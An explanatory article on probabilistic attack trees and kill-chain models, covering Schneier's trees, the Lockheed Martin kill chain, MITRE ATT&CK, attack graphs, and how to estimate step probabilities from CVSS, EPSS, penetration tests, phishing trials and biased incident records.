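# Probabilistic attack trees and kill-chain models: estimating whether a multi-stage attack succeeds

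## Attack trees, kill chains and the probability they estimate

Security engineers use attack trees and kill chains to break an attack on a computer system into steps. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and individual steps at the bottom. A kill chain is a sequence of stages, each of which the attacker must complete. Both models started as aids to planning defences. An analyst who assigns every step a probability of success can also use either model to calculate the end-to-end success probability, which is the chance that one attempt reaches its final goal.

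The models split an attack into steps because nobody has records of enough attacks on one particular server to estimate the overall chance of success directly. There may well be evidence about individual steps, such as how often staff open a deceptive email or how often a monitoring team notices a large transfer of data. The models combine this evidence into an estimate for the whole attack.

### From fault trees to attack trees

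Engineers who study accidents draw fault trees. The top of the tree is a failure, such as the loss of cooling in a plant, and the branches below list the component failures that could cause it. Cooling might stop if a pipe bursts, or if the main pump and the backup pump both break down. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) names fault trees as the inspiration for attack trees. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk) notes that people usually credit attack trees to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, but that the tradition looks much older if one counts the work on fault trees.

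Schneier gave the method its name and its best-known example. He filed a patent on it in December 1996 and explained it to programmers in a magazine article three years later. The patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (Schneier, 1998), treats accidents and attacks as one problem. It describes a system's safety as its security "with entropy as the attacker" and uses the same analysis for both. The shared analysis works for the diagram but less well for the probabilities. An attacker, unlike a failing pump, can choose a day when the backup is out for repair, and the chance that a step succeeds depends on who is trying it.

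*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses opening a safe as its example. The attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, arrange for the installer to fit it badly, or learn the combination. Learning the combination breaks down further into finding it written down or getting it from someone who knows it. The attacker might bribe, blackmail or threaten that person, or overhear them mention the combination in conversation.

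Four terms describe this tree and every other:

- A **leaf step** is a step at the bottom that the analyst does not break down any further, such as cutting open the safe. In a probabilistic tree each leaf step has its own probability.
- An **OR node** is a subgoal for which one successful child is enough. "Learn the combination" is an OR node.
- An **AND node** is a subgoal that needs all of its children to succeed. Eavesdropping is one: the attacker has to be listening, and someone has to say the combination aloud.
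- A **route** is one set of steps that is sufficient to reach the goal.

The safe tree has nine leaf steps and eight routes. Seven routes have a single step each, and the eighth combines the two eavesdropping steps.

Mauw and Oostdijk showed that any tree can be rewritten as such a list. Wherever an AND node has an OR node among its children, the analyst copies the AND node once for each alternative, and repeats this until only one level is left. Their example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch in a restaurant, flattens into six routes. Two trees that flatten into the same list describe the same attacks, so the shape of a tree is partly a matter of taste.

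Schneier first labeled each leaf "possible" or "impossible". An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. In the article's illustration, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. He calculated costs in a similar way, giving an OR node the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node the sum of its children's costs. In the patent's version, eavesdropping costs $60,000 because it requires both listening, which costs $20,000, and getting someone to speak, which costs $40,000.

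A leaf could also hold a probability. The patent gives picking the lock a 70% chance of success, cutting the safe open 80%, listening in 60%, and getting someone to say the combination 20%. Schneier warned that all such values were only examples. He offered no data for them, and the only way he gave to get data was to research the system in question, including through interviews and security reports. He recognized that any tree would be incomplete and suggested adding leaves for "unknown attack" under the OR nodes, with a higher probability the less time the analyst had spent thinking. That is a sensible rule of thumb, though the resulting probability reflects the analyst's effort and provides little information about the safe.

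### The Lockheed Martin kill chain

The second family of models came from the military. American targeting doctrine describes an attack on an enemy as a series of steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and speaks of a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, turned this around. The three worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and their chain describes what an intruder has to do to the defender. It has seven stages:

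1. reconnaissance: choosing and researching a target;
2. weaponization: packing malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document;
3. delivery: getting it to the target;
4. exploitation: the code runs;
5. installation: the intruder gains a lasting foothold;
6. command and control: the foothold opens a channel back to the intruder;
7. actions on objectives: usually collecting data and taking it out.

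The intruder must get through all seven stages, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain", as Hutchins and colleagues put it. They illustrated this with three intrusion attempts that Lockheed Martin observed in March 2009. The third used a software flaw that the vendor did not yet know about, so ordinary patching could not have stopped it. But the defenders blocked it because the intruders had reused a network address and a backdoor from their earlier attempts.

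The case illustrates well why defenders should study every stage, but it is thin evidence about success rates because it covers only three attempts on one company, all of which failed. The claim about a single mitigation holds only if that mitigation always works. A control that stops half of the attempts at one stage halves the intruder's chance of passing that stage but doesn't break the chain, and the intruder may try again, as this one did the next day.

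Hutchins and colleagues wrote of lowering the adversary's "likelihood of success" with each new attempt, but they gave no likelihood for any stage and no formula for combining the stages. They designed the kill chain to find missing defences. Other people later used it to estimate probabilities, which it was not designed to do.

### MITRE ATT&CK

Seven stages are too coarse for many purposes. "Installation", for example, covers dozens of different things an intruder might do. The usual source of finer detail is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its main division is between tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as an attacker's reason for doing something and a technique as how the attacker does it. For example, an attacker whose tactic is to obtain passwords might use the technique of extracting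 them from a computer's memory.

MITRE built the first version of ATT&CK in 2013 for exercises on its own network and released it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). Most of the literature on attack modelling uses a version with 14 tactics, the number in the October 2021 release notes reproduced by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In April 2026 MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026), so there are now 15. The October release has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under these 15 tactics for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Comparing an older estimate with a newer one therefore requires knowing which version each analyst used.

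ATT&CK has no probabilities either. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Strom and colleagues list every item of data that a technique's entry can hold, including the systems it works on, the permissions it requires, examples of its use, and ways to detect and prevent it. The list does not include a success rate. Counting the examples would not provide one, because they come largely from public reports, and Strom and colleagues concede that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. A technique with many examples has been reported often, but the count doesn't measure how often it failed.

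MITRE states that ATT&CK's tactics are unordered and that a single intrusion may not include all of them, so the matrix should not be read as a kill chain of 15 stages, even though it shows the tactics in a row. An analyst who gave each tactic a probability and multiplied all 15 would include steps that many attacks never need, and the estimated probability of success would be far too low.

### How a chain, a tree and an attack graph differ

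A kill chain is an attack tree with a single AND node. The goal is at the top and the seven stages are its children. All seven must succeed, so there is only one route to the goal.

Drawing it this way loses the order of the steps, because Mauw and Oostdijk treat an attack as an unordered collection of them. Later versions of the notation add a sequential AND node, whose children must succeed from left to right. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the example of a pickpocket who relies on luck and must already be walking beside his victim when a traffic accident happens.

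A kill chain doesn't show the different ways an attacker can complete a stage. Hutchins and colleagues named email attachments, websites and USB sticks as the most common means of delivery that Lockheed Martin saw between 2004 and 2010. A chain combines all three into a single "delivery" stage with one probability, whereas an attack tree makes delivery an OR node with a child for each, so the analyst has to estimate how likely each one is to work. Both models are valid, but a reader who sees one probability for a stage should ask which alternatives it includes.

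An attack graph, unlike an attack tree, is a model of a network, usually generated by software from data about machines and their weaknesses. Each point is a machine or privilege that an attacker might gain, and each arrow is a move from one to another. A person draws an attack tree downwards from one goal, whereas an attack graph starts from the network and can be used for many goals. A single leaf step in a tree, such as "reach the server", may correspond to hundreds of paths in an attack graph. Mauw and Oostdijk found so little contact between the two lines of research that they called attack graphs "an entirely different field".

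Many attack trees are not strictly trees. If two branches depend on the same step, the analyst may draw that step once, with two lines leading up from it. The result is a directed acyclic graph with a single goal at the top, but security engineers still call it an attack tree.

### Marginal and conditional probability

"The chance that this step succeeds" can mean its marginal probability, which is taken over all attempts, or its conditional stage probability, which is the chance of completing the stage given that the same attempt has completed all earlier ones. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on similar companies. They get inside in 40 attempts, and in 20 of those they then gain administrator rights. The second step's marginal probability is 20/100, or 0.2, and its conditional stage probability is 20/40, or 0.5.

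The probability that a chain succeeds is the product of each step's conditional probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying 0.4 for entry by the conditional probability of 0.5 for the second step gives 0.2, which matches the 20 of 100 attempts that completed both steps. Multiplying 0.4 by the second step's marginal probability of 0.2 gives only 0.08, because it counts the 60 attempts that never gained entry as failures twice.

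Hutchins and colleagues point out that when defenders detect an intruder at one stage of the kill chain, they can assume that the earlier stages have already succeeded. A trial that gives testers a working account at the start skips those stages. Its result may not apply to attackers who had to break in, because the attempts that survive the early stages may come from abler attackers or be aimed at weaker targets.

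### Success given an attempt

The probability of success at the top of the tree is also conditional on somebody making the attempt, though analysts often don't say so. An attempt here means one attack by a specified attacker on a specified target, within a stated time and budget. Schneier complained in his article that "security" means nothing until one has asked "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?", and the same is true of a probability of breaking it.

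The result is the chance that an attack succeeds if someone tries it, not the chance of being attacked. Schneier's patent separates the two with a second set of percentages for the safe, which gives how likely the attacker is to choose each method. Cutting the safe open has an 80% chance of success in the first set and a 30% chance of being chosen in the second. The second set's figures for the four main methods add up to 100%, so they also assume that someone is attacking the safe. The distinction is easy to miss. Schneier himself introduced the first set as the chance that an attacker will perform each attack, and explained only after presenting the figures that he meant the chance that the attack succeeds.

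An attack tree estimates the probability that an attempt succeeds, which is only one input to an expected loss. The older risk tools that Schneier wanted to improve on combined the frequency of a threat with its cost to get an "annual loss expectancy". Suppose two companies each have a 10% chance of losing their records in any one attempt. If the first faces 20 attempts a year and the second faces one every five years, the first should expect two successful thefts a year and the second one every fifty years. The expected loss also depends on the cost of each theft, which varies with the records.

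### A running example

Suppose an attacker wants to copy records from a company's internal server. The attacker can get into the network by sending a deceptive email to a member of staff or by exploiting a public-facing service that the company has failed to patch. Either is enough, so entry is an OR node. Once inside, the attacker must gain higher privileges, reach the server, and transfer the data out without being stopped.

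| Step | Place in the tree | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive email | child of the OR node "entry" | 0.3 |
| Unpatched public service | child of the OR node "entry" | 0.2 |
| Gain higher privileges | required after entry | 0.5 |
| Reach the server | required | 0.6 |
| Remove the data unstopped | required | 0.5 |

The top of the tree is an AND node whose four children are entry and the three steps that follow it. The tree has five leaf steps and two routes, one starting with the email and the other with the public service. Both routes share the last three steps.

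The values are not taken from any company or data set. Each entry figure is the probability that the attacker gets in by that route if they try it. The other three are conditional stage probabilities. For example, 0.6 is the probability that an attacker who has already got in and gained higher privileges reaches the server. An analyst needs rules for combining these five numbers into one, and must decide whether an attacker whose email fails will then try the public service, and whether a company that falls for the email is also more likely to have neglected its public service.

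## Specifying the attack and drawing the model

The running example gives five probabilities without describing the attacker. A criminal group with months to work would have different chances at every step than a student with a free weekend. The probability that the attack succeeds also depends on whether the company counts one copied record as a success for the attacker, or only the whole database. An analyst has to settle points like these first, because the steps have no definite probabilities until then.

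### Stating the question

*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) shows how easily a question about a tree can be ambiguous. "What are the costs of the considered scenario?" does not specify whether the costs are the attacker's or the defender's. Even "What are the costs of the attacker?" could mean the lowest, highest or average cost. A probability of success avoids the first ambiguity, because the defender's chance is one minus the attacker's, but the analyst still has to describe the attack.

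Schneier lists skill, access, money and aversion to risk as the traits that distinguish attackers. Organized criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, whereas graduate students studying a system will not usually bribe or blackmail anyone. These traits can remove whole branches of a tree, and they change the values on the branches that remain. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* notes that the prices in its tree are for an attacker who hires other people for each task. For a skilled attacker who does the work personally, hours may be a better measure than dollars.

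The analyst should compare the attacker's budget with the total cost of each route. Schneier's eavesdropping attack on the safe requires two steps, costing $20,000 and $40,000, so an attacker with $50,000 can afford either step but not both. The attacker's starting access matters just as much. In the running example, an employee who can already log in to the network completes the entry step with probability 1.

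The analyst has to include defences in the description of the target and know which of them the probabilities already reflect. Kordy and colleagues draw defences as separate nodes. In one of their trees, an outsider's attack on a server has a 0.4 chance of success and a firewall has a 0.4 chance of stopping it, so the attack gets through with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This calculation is correct only if the attack's 0.4 chance of success is for a server without a firewall. If that number came from companies that had firewalls, the calculation would count the firewall twice.

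Whether an attacker can meet a time limit depends on how the work is organized. Kordy and colleagues add up the durations of steps done in sequence and take the longest duration when steps run in parallel. If an attack needs 20 days of research on the staff and 15 days to prepare tools, one person needs 35 days, while two people who split the tasks need 20. With a limit of 30 days, only the pair can finish preparing.

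The analyst must also decide whether detection ends the attempt. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004), model a small network in which an intrusion detection system watches some of the connections and raises an alarm when it recognizes an attack. The alarm does not stop the intruder, so the attack graph includes routes that trigger it. An analyst who assumes that detection ends the attempt has to discard those routes. The intruder can still succeed under that assumption, because only one of the available steps sets off the alarm, and the intruder can avoid detection by launching it from an internal machine whose connection to the target is unmonitored, which adds one step to the attack.

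For the running example, the analyst might specify two experienced criminals with publicly available tools, $50,000 and no inside help. The target could be a company of 500 people that monitors its network during office hours. The attackers succeed if they hold a copy of at least 90% of the customer records within 30 days of their first email or probe. They fail if the company cuts off their access before they have that copy, but an alarm alone does not end the attempt.

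### One tree, several definitions of success

Formal definitions of attack trees specify which sequences of steps a tree contains. Mantel and Probst point out in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* (2019) that these definitions do not specify when the steps achieve the goal at the top of the tree. The same tree can therefore have several success criteria, and Mantel and Probst describe three choices an analyst has to make.

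One of these choices, called purity, is whether other actions may happen between the steps of the attack. The analyst can allow any other action, allow any except the attacker's own, or allow none. Persistence is whether the attacker must reach the goal only at some moment or keep it from then on. A bank robber has succeeded even if he later spends the money, but a spy who wants a system's master key may need to keep up with every change of key. Causality is the link required between the attack and the goal, with four options ranging from no link at all to a requirement that the attacker has reached the goal directly after the last step. These choices have three, two and four options respectively, which gives 24 possible criteria for one tree.

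A loose criterion, which allows any other actions between the steps of an attack, can count a sequence as a successful attack when it isn't one. Mantel and Probst describe a robbery as four actions: Eva enters the bank, draws a pistol, takes a million dollars and leaves. They then imagine that Eva enters and leaves, draws the pistol outside, puts it away, goes back in, applies for a loan of a million dollars, takes the money and leaves. All four actions occur in the right order and she ends up with the money, so the loose criterion counts this as a successful robbery, even though the bank lent her the money.

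An attack that meets a stricter criterion for success also meets the looser ones, so a stricter criterion can lower the probability of success but never raise it. Suppose attackers obtain the records in 20 of 100 attempts, and in 6 of those 20 the police later seize the only copy. The probability of success is 20% if the attackers only have to obtain the records and 14% if they must also keep them.

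Even the strictest of the 24 criteria leaves a gap, because its test of causality compares only times. An attacker who bought the records from an employee last week still has them when the intrusion ends, so the intrusion would count as a success. An analyst can exclude this case by defining the goal as, for example, "obtain records that the attacker did not already have".

Published work often leaves the criterion unstated. Mantel and Probst examined five methods for generating or refining attack trees and found it much harder than they expected to work out which criterion each used. They found no method that required the goal to persist.

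### Three ways to build the model

An analyst who draws a tree by hand starts with the attacker's goal, lists ways to achieve it, and repeats this for each subgoal. Schneier recommends then giving the tree to someone else to extend, possibly several times over months. O'Reilly praises how quickly and easily people can create attack trees, but Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, calls creating them very hard. Both could be right, since a first sketch takes much less work than a tree that other people can rely on.

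Shostack describes a team that drew six large trees of threats to American elections. Its members collected threats through a literature review, brainstorming and their own research. They tried and failed to sort these into a tree as a group, so individuals had to do it. The main advantage of building a tree by hand is that people can include anything they think of, such as bribery, stolen keys or deceptive emails, but the tree omits whatever nobody thought of.

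Software can generate an attack graph, but it needs a lot of data. Sheyner and Wing's program requires a list of the machines, the connections that the firewalls allow, which machines trust one another, and the services and known weaknesses on each machine. It also needs a rule for each weakness, stating what an attacker must already have to exploit it and what the attacker gains. Sheyner and Wing call entering this by hand "tedious, error-prone, and unrealistic for networks of more than a few nodes". They took much of it from other software instead, but a scanner that probes the network from outside finds only part of the necessary information, and the inventory program they used had incomplete lists of weaknesses.

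Once the data exist, the program can produce and update the graph quickly. With 30 rules, it generated graphs with more than 300 nodes and 3,000 edges in a few minutes. On a test network of six machines, it found 20 paths to the target. When Sheyner and Wing added one firewall rule and ran it again, two paths remained. Adding a second rule removed both. An analyst working by hand would have to check every branch again after each change.

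Generated graphs tend to miss attacks on people. One of Sheyner and Wing's rules lets the intruder take over a machine when its user visits a prepared web page, but the rule leaves out the work of persuading the user to visit. The graph then includes the route but makes it look easier than it is, which affects a probability estimate differently from omitting the route. Either error could occur with the deceptive email in the running example. According to Mantel and Probst, generated trees also tend to lack the informative subgoals that help a person read and check them.

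The easiest method is to take stages from a standard list such as ATT&CK. The list gives analysts a common vocabulary, which makes their estimates easier to compare, but it does not specify which steps an attack needs or which ones are alternatives. It also tends to miss details specific to the target, such as an old contractor account that still works. An analyst can combine the three methods by drawing the upper part of the tree by hand, generating a graph for a subgoal such as "reach the server", and using ATT&CK as a checklist.

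### When two trees are equivalent

Two analysts rarely draw the same tree. Mauw and Oostdijk give the example of an attacker who learns a password by approaching the victim, making small talk and watching them type it. One tree groups the approach and the small talk under "prepare victim", while the other groups the steps differently. Mauw and Oostdijk define the trees as equivalent because both describe the same set of routes.

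Mauw and Oostdijk give two rules for turning a tree into an equivalent one. The first copies AND nodes, as in the step that turned the free-lunch tree into a list. The second removes an AND node whose parent is also an AND node and moves its children up to that parent. They show that two trees are equivalent exactly when applying these rules, forwards or backwards, turns one into the other.

Equivalent trees do not always give the same number. Write △ for the rule that combines values at an AND node and ▽ for the rule at an OR node. The order and grouping of the values must not matter for either rule, and △ must distribute over ▽:

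x △ (y ▽ z) = (x △ y) ▽ (x △ z)

If these conditions hold, every equivalent tree gives the same result. The table's cost, damage, skill and blocking examples come from Mauw and Oostdijk, and the answers for probability come from the same test.

| Question | Rule at an OR node | Rule at an AND node | Same result for equivalent trees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | minimum | sum | yes |
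| Greatest damage | maximum | sum | yes |
| Lowest skill that is enough | minimum | maximum | yes |
| Cost of blocking every attack | sum | minimum | no |
| Probability of the best single route | maximum | product | yes |
| Probability that at least one route works, treating branches as independent | p + q − pq | product | no |

The rule for blocking attacks fails because flattening a tree can repeat a step. Suppose an attack needs step A and either B or C, and blocking them costs $2,000, $3,000 and $3,000 respectively. In the original tree, the defender can block A for $2,000 or both B and C for $6,000, so the minimum cost is $2,000. The flattened tree has two routes, A with B and A with C. The rule counts the cost of blocking A once for each route, so it gives $4,000 for the same defence.

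Repeated steps cause the same problem with probabilities. In the running example, the two ways in have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If they are independent, at least one works with probability 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44. Multiplying by 0.5 for gaining higher privileges gives 0.22. Flattening this part of the tree gives two routes with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, which the OR rule combines into 0.235. This is higher because the attacker now gets two separate chances to gain higher privileges. Kordy and colleagues warn that an analyst can work up the tree in this way only if it contains no dependent actions. The two routes in the flattened tree are dependent because they share a step. It is safer to draw each step once and calculate from that tree.

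### Choosing the stages

A stage needs an observable end, so that two people reading the same record of an attack would agree on whether the attacker completed the stage. Sheyner and Wing's rules are a good example to follow because each one lists the effects of an action, such as "user-level privileges on the host". A stage called "understand the network" has no observable end, so nobody could count how often attackers complete it.

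Failure at a stage must also stop the attack. To check this, the analyst can delete the step and see whether the attacker can still reach the goal. Sheyner and Wing automated this check, and in one of their networks, removing one step, a scan of the internal machines, left the intruder with no route. In the running example, an attacker who can't use the unpatched public service can still use the deceptive email, so the service belongs under an OR node and is not a separate stage.

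Finally, no two stages should count the same obstacle. Detection is easy to count twice because it can happen at any point in an attack. Suppose that 100 attempts in the running example reach the server. The company detects and stops 40 of them, another 10 fail for technical reasons, and 50 get the data out. The stage "remove the data unstopped" therefore has a probability of 0.5, which already includes the risk of detection. An analyst who adds a stage called "avoid detection", with a probability of 0.6, would calculate 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and leave out 20 of the 50 successes. To show detection separately, the analyst must also change the probability of removing the data to 50/60, or about 0.83, because 50 of the 60 attempts that avoid detection get the data out. The result is then 0.6 × 50/60 = 0.5.

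An analyst using the latest versions of ATT&CK could count detection a third time. These versions replace the "Defense Evasion" tactic with "Stealth", which covers hiding from security tools that still work, and "Defense Impairment", which covers disabling them. Some techniques appear under both, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). If the analyst made each tactic a stage with a probability of 0.6, the estimate would fall to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. The same error can go unnoticed in earlier stages. If the probability of gaining higher privileges is estimated from data on monitored networks, it already reflects the attackers whom defenders removed at that point.

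### Looking for missing routes

A missing route usually makes the estimated probability of success too low, so analysts search for routes in several ways, including studying past incidents. Shostack reproduces a tree of financial fraud by employees that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners derived from real cases. It includes methods that an outsider might not think of, such as paying wages to employees who do not exist. However, a tree of past cases can include only the methods that somebody discovered.

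A second team can find routes that the first overlooked, especially if it starts from a different place. Shostack suggests several ways to divide the top of a tree, so one team could consider attacks on people, processes and technology while another follows a product through design, production, distribution, use and disposal. Comparing the trees works best if the second team has not seen the first team's tree, because people who start from a finished tree tend to look for variations on it.

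In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack its systems. If they get in by a route that is not in the tree, the tree is incomplete. Finding no new route is weaker evidence that the tree is complete, because testers have limited time and usually are not allowed to bribe or blackmail anyone. Testers can also try steps that the analyst considered impossible, which is one reason to follow Shostack's advice to mark such steps in the tree instead of deleting them.

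None of these searches can prove that a tree is complete. Shostack gives the example of a safe that an attacker freezes with liquid nitrogen and breaks with a hammer. An analyst who asks how to open the safe without the combination may not think of this. Nothing in the tree shows how many branches it should have.

Mantel and Probst define a complete attack tree as one that contains every attack that succeeds in at least one possible run of a system model. A tree can then be proved complete for a particular model, but this doesn't prove that the model includes everything an attacker could use. Sheyner and Wing's guarantee that their method misses no attack has the same limit. After generating a graph for their small network, they added an outside computer from which an employee worked remotely, and gave the intruder ways to take it over and steal the employee's login. The new graph was much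 larger, with 362 states. The first graph was exhaustive for its model but contained no route through the employee's computer.

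## Finding probabilities for the individual steps

Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, argue that data are often easier to find for a whole attack than for its individual steps. Most companies can find out how often criminals copy cards at cash machines, but may have no figures for how often they do it with a particular type of device. Analysts break an attack into steps partly because they expect the opposite, that a simple step will be easier to estimate than a whole attack.

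For each leaf step, analysts need the probability that the specified attacker completes it against the specified target, given that the earlier steps succeeded. They often have to borrow numbers collected for another purpose. Most available numbers measure something slightly different, and the difference can make the estimate useless.

### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Almost every published flaw has a score, so analysts have often turned these scores into probabilities. Buldas and colleagues describe a method by Benini and Sicari in which the starting values for a tree's leaves come from CVSS and experts then adjust them.

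One way to convert a CVSS score into a probability is to divide it by ten. Another uses only the part of the score that describes how easy the flaw is to exploit. In CVSS version 2, an older edition, this part multiplies weights for how the attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, and how many times the attacker must log in. Analysts double the product so that the easiest flaws get a value close to 1. A flaw that an attacker can reach over the network, with medium complexity and no login, gets 2 × 1.0 × 0.61 × 0.704 = 0.86.

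If that flaw exposes only some of the data on a machine, its overall score is 4.3, so dividing by ten gives 0.43, half as much. A flaw that is equally easy to exploit but gives the attacker complete control scores 9.3, which becomes 0.93. The second number is higher because the damage is worse, not because the attack is more likely to work.

Neither conversion is based on data. The designers of CVSS chose the weights to rank flaws by severity, and did not derive them from counts of successful and failed attacks. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* calculates that only about 6% of flaws with a score of 7 or more showed signs of exploitation in the following 30 days. An analyst who read a score of 7 as a 70% chance of exploitation would be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

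Some researchers avoid probabilities and rate the effort an attack needs. In *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, Wang, Singhal and Jajodia illustrate this with a small network, assuming a "resistance" of 10 for each hard exploit and 2 or 1 for the easy ones. They add the resistances of steps that must follow one another and combine alternatives like parallel resistors in a circuit. The network's total is about 11.9, of which 10 comes from the last exploit. Such a total can help compare two versions of the same network, but it can't be converted into a chance of success without data on how often attackers overcome a given resistance.

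### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates probabilities from observed attacks. It is a machine-learning model that gives every published vulnerability a daily score, the estimated chance that somebody will observe exploitation activity against it within the next 30 days. The activity data come from a few security companies with sensors on their customers' networks. Older papers may use a different definition. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the original model predicted activity in the first year after a vulnerability's publication.

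Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives the release date of the current version, version 5, as June 15, 2026. *EPSS Models*, the documentation for the company's data service, lists it alongside version 4. On data from May 4, 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on a measure for which a perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how well each model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. A model could rank them perfectly even if every probability it gave was twice as high as it should be. Empirical Security also claims that version 5 is better calibrated, but the announcement gives no figure for this.

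An EPSS score estimates the probability of exploitation activity anywhere the sensors reach. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore not be the probability of a leaf step, which concerns a single target. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that less than 5% of exploited vulnerabilities reach more than 10% of organizations, so a vulnerability may score 0.9 even though most companies will never see an attack on it.

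The EPSS documentation, quoted in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), defines activity as evidence that someone attempted exploitation, whether or not the attempt worked. A leaf step already assumes that the attacker tries, so an EPSS score of 0.9 for the flaw in the running example's public service would help very little in estimating whether the attempt succeeds. It would be more useful for estimating the number of attacks per year.

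### NIST's proposal and its independence assumption

Agencies and companies publish lists of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, but those lists can be incomplete. In a paper for the American standards agency NIST, Mell and Spring propose using a vulnerability's past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that it has already been exploited. They call the result LEV, for "likely exploited vulnerabilities".

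The calculation divides the time since the vulnerability's first score into windows of 30 days and takes the score at the start of each. If s₁ is the score for the first window, 1 − s₁ is the chance that nobody observed exploitation in that window. Multiplying these values gives the chance that nobody observed it in any window, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that somebody did:

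LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score shrinks in proportion. Mell and Spring apply the formula to a flaw in a website add-on. The flaw had 20 scores between May 2023 and December 2024, none above 0.16, but they combine to an LEV of 0.70.

Multiplying this way is valid only if each score is the right probability for a vulnerability that was not exploited in any earlier window. Mell and Spring think this assumption is reasonable because EPSS deliberately leaves past exploitation out of its inputs. They also argue that past exploitation makes further exploitation more likely, so the scores are too low for vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. They therefore write the formula with "≥" and treat LEV as a lower bound.

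The same fact can instead make the result too high. If EPSS gives similar scores to vulnerabilities that attackers already use and to ones they have ignored, the score is an average of the two groups. It is then too high for the ignored ones, which are the ones the formula needs scores for. Suppose 100 vulnerabilities each have a score of 0.05 for 20 windows in a row, and attackers exploit five of them in each window, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. The formula predicts that about 64 of the 100 will have been exploited by the end. That is correct if attackers pick five at random each time, but if they exploit the same five throughout, the total is only five.

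Mell and Spring say that LEV may wrongly assume independence, which could amplify small mistakes in the scores. They do not know how large the error is, because the data needed to test LEV are not public. They do report that fewer than 60% of the vulnerabilities on the American government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities have an LEV above 0.1. LEV also has the other limits of EPSS, since an LEV of 0.70 means only that somebody has probably seen an attempt somewhere.

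### Penetration tests and phishing trials

Tests on real organizations give more direct evidence about a leaf step, because somebody tries the step and either completes it or fails. But the results depend on who the testers were. If professional testers start with an ordinary staff account at ten companies and gain administrator rights at eight, 0.8 is an estimate of the conditional probability that skilled people complete that stage, given the same kind of account and the same amount of time. Less skilled attackers would probably do worse, and criminals with more patience or fewer scruples might do better.

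Test reports also tend to record successes more fully than failures. Clients pay to learn about weaknesses, so a report describes the method that worked and may leave out those that failed. An analyst who wants a success rate has to ask the testers how many attempts they made. Companies that pay for tests may also have better defences than those that don't, which would bias the sample.

In a phishing trial, a company sends its own staff a harmless imitation of a deceptive email and counts how many people click. This gives a rate per person and per message, but the leaf "deceptive email" covers a whole campaign. If 4% of staff click and recipients decide independently, an attacker who emails 50 people will get at least one click with probability 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ = 0.87.

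An attacker may still fail to get in after someone clicks, because the malicious file may not run or a second login check may block a stolen password. If one click in ten leads to a foothold, each message has a 0.4% chance of getting the attacker in, and 50 messages have a chance of 1 − 0.996⁵⁰ = 0.18. This leaf needs that last figure, but a careless analyst could use the same trial to enter 0.04, the chance of a click on one message, or 0.87, the chance of at least one click across all 50. Even the 0.18 depends on the one-in-ten figure, which the trial did not measure.

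Researchers have also recorded how long attackers take to compromise a system, but an analyst can turn these times into a probability only after setting a time limit.

### Incident records

Incident records describe real attackers, which tests cannot do. However, Strom and colleagues concede that most incidents never become public. This matters more because an attack's chance of being recorded depends on how it ended, so the missing incidents differ from the recorded ones.

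Suppose 100 attempts in the running example reach the server and the attackers remove the data in 50 of them, so the true conditional stage probability is 0.5. Of the successful thefts, 60% become public, because the records appear for sale or the law requires the company to tell its customers. Companies that stop a theft have little reason to announce it, and only 10% do. The public record contains 30 successes and 5 failures, and an analyst who divides 30 by 35 gets 0.86.

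The bias has a simple form if one uses odds, meaning successes divided by failures:

recorded odds = true odds × (share of successes recorded ÷ share of failures recorded)

Here the true odds are 1 to 1, the ratio is 60/10 = 6, and the recorded odds are 6 to 1. An analyst who knew the ratio could divide the recorded odds by it to recover the true odds, but the ratio is usually a guess. If the analyst guessed 3, the corrected odds would be 2 to 1 and the probability 0.67, still well above the true value of 0.5.

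Records from inside a company can be biased in the opposite direction. A monitoring team knows about nearly every theft it stopped but may never learn of those that went unnoticed. If its log contains 90% of the 50 failures and 20% of the 50 successes, it has 45 failures and 10 successes, which gives an estimated success probability of 0.18. The same 100 attempts can therefore yield an estimate of 0.86 or 0.18 depending on the records used, so an analyst has to find out who wrote a record and how they heard of each attack.

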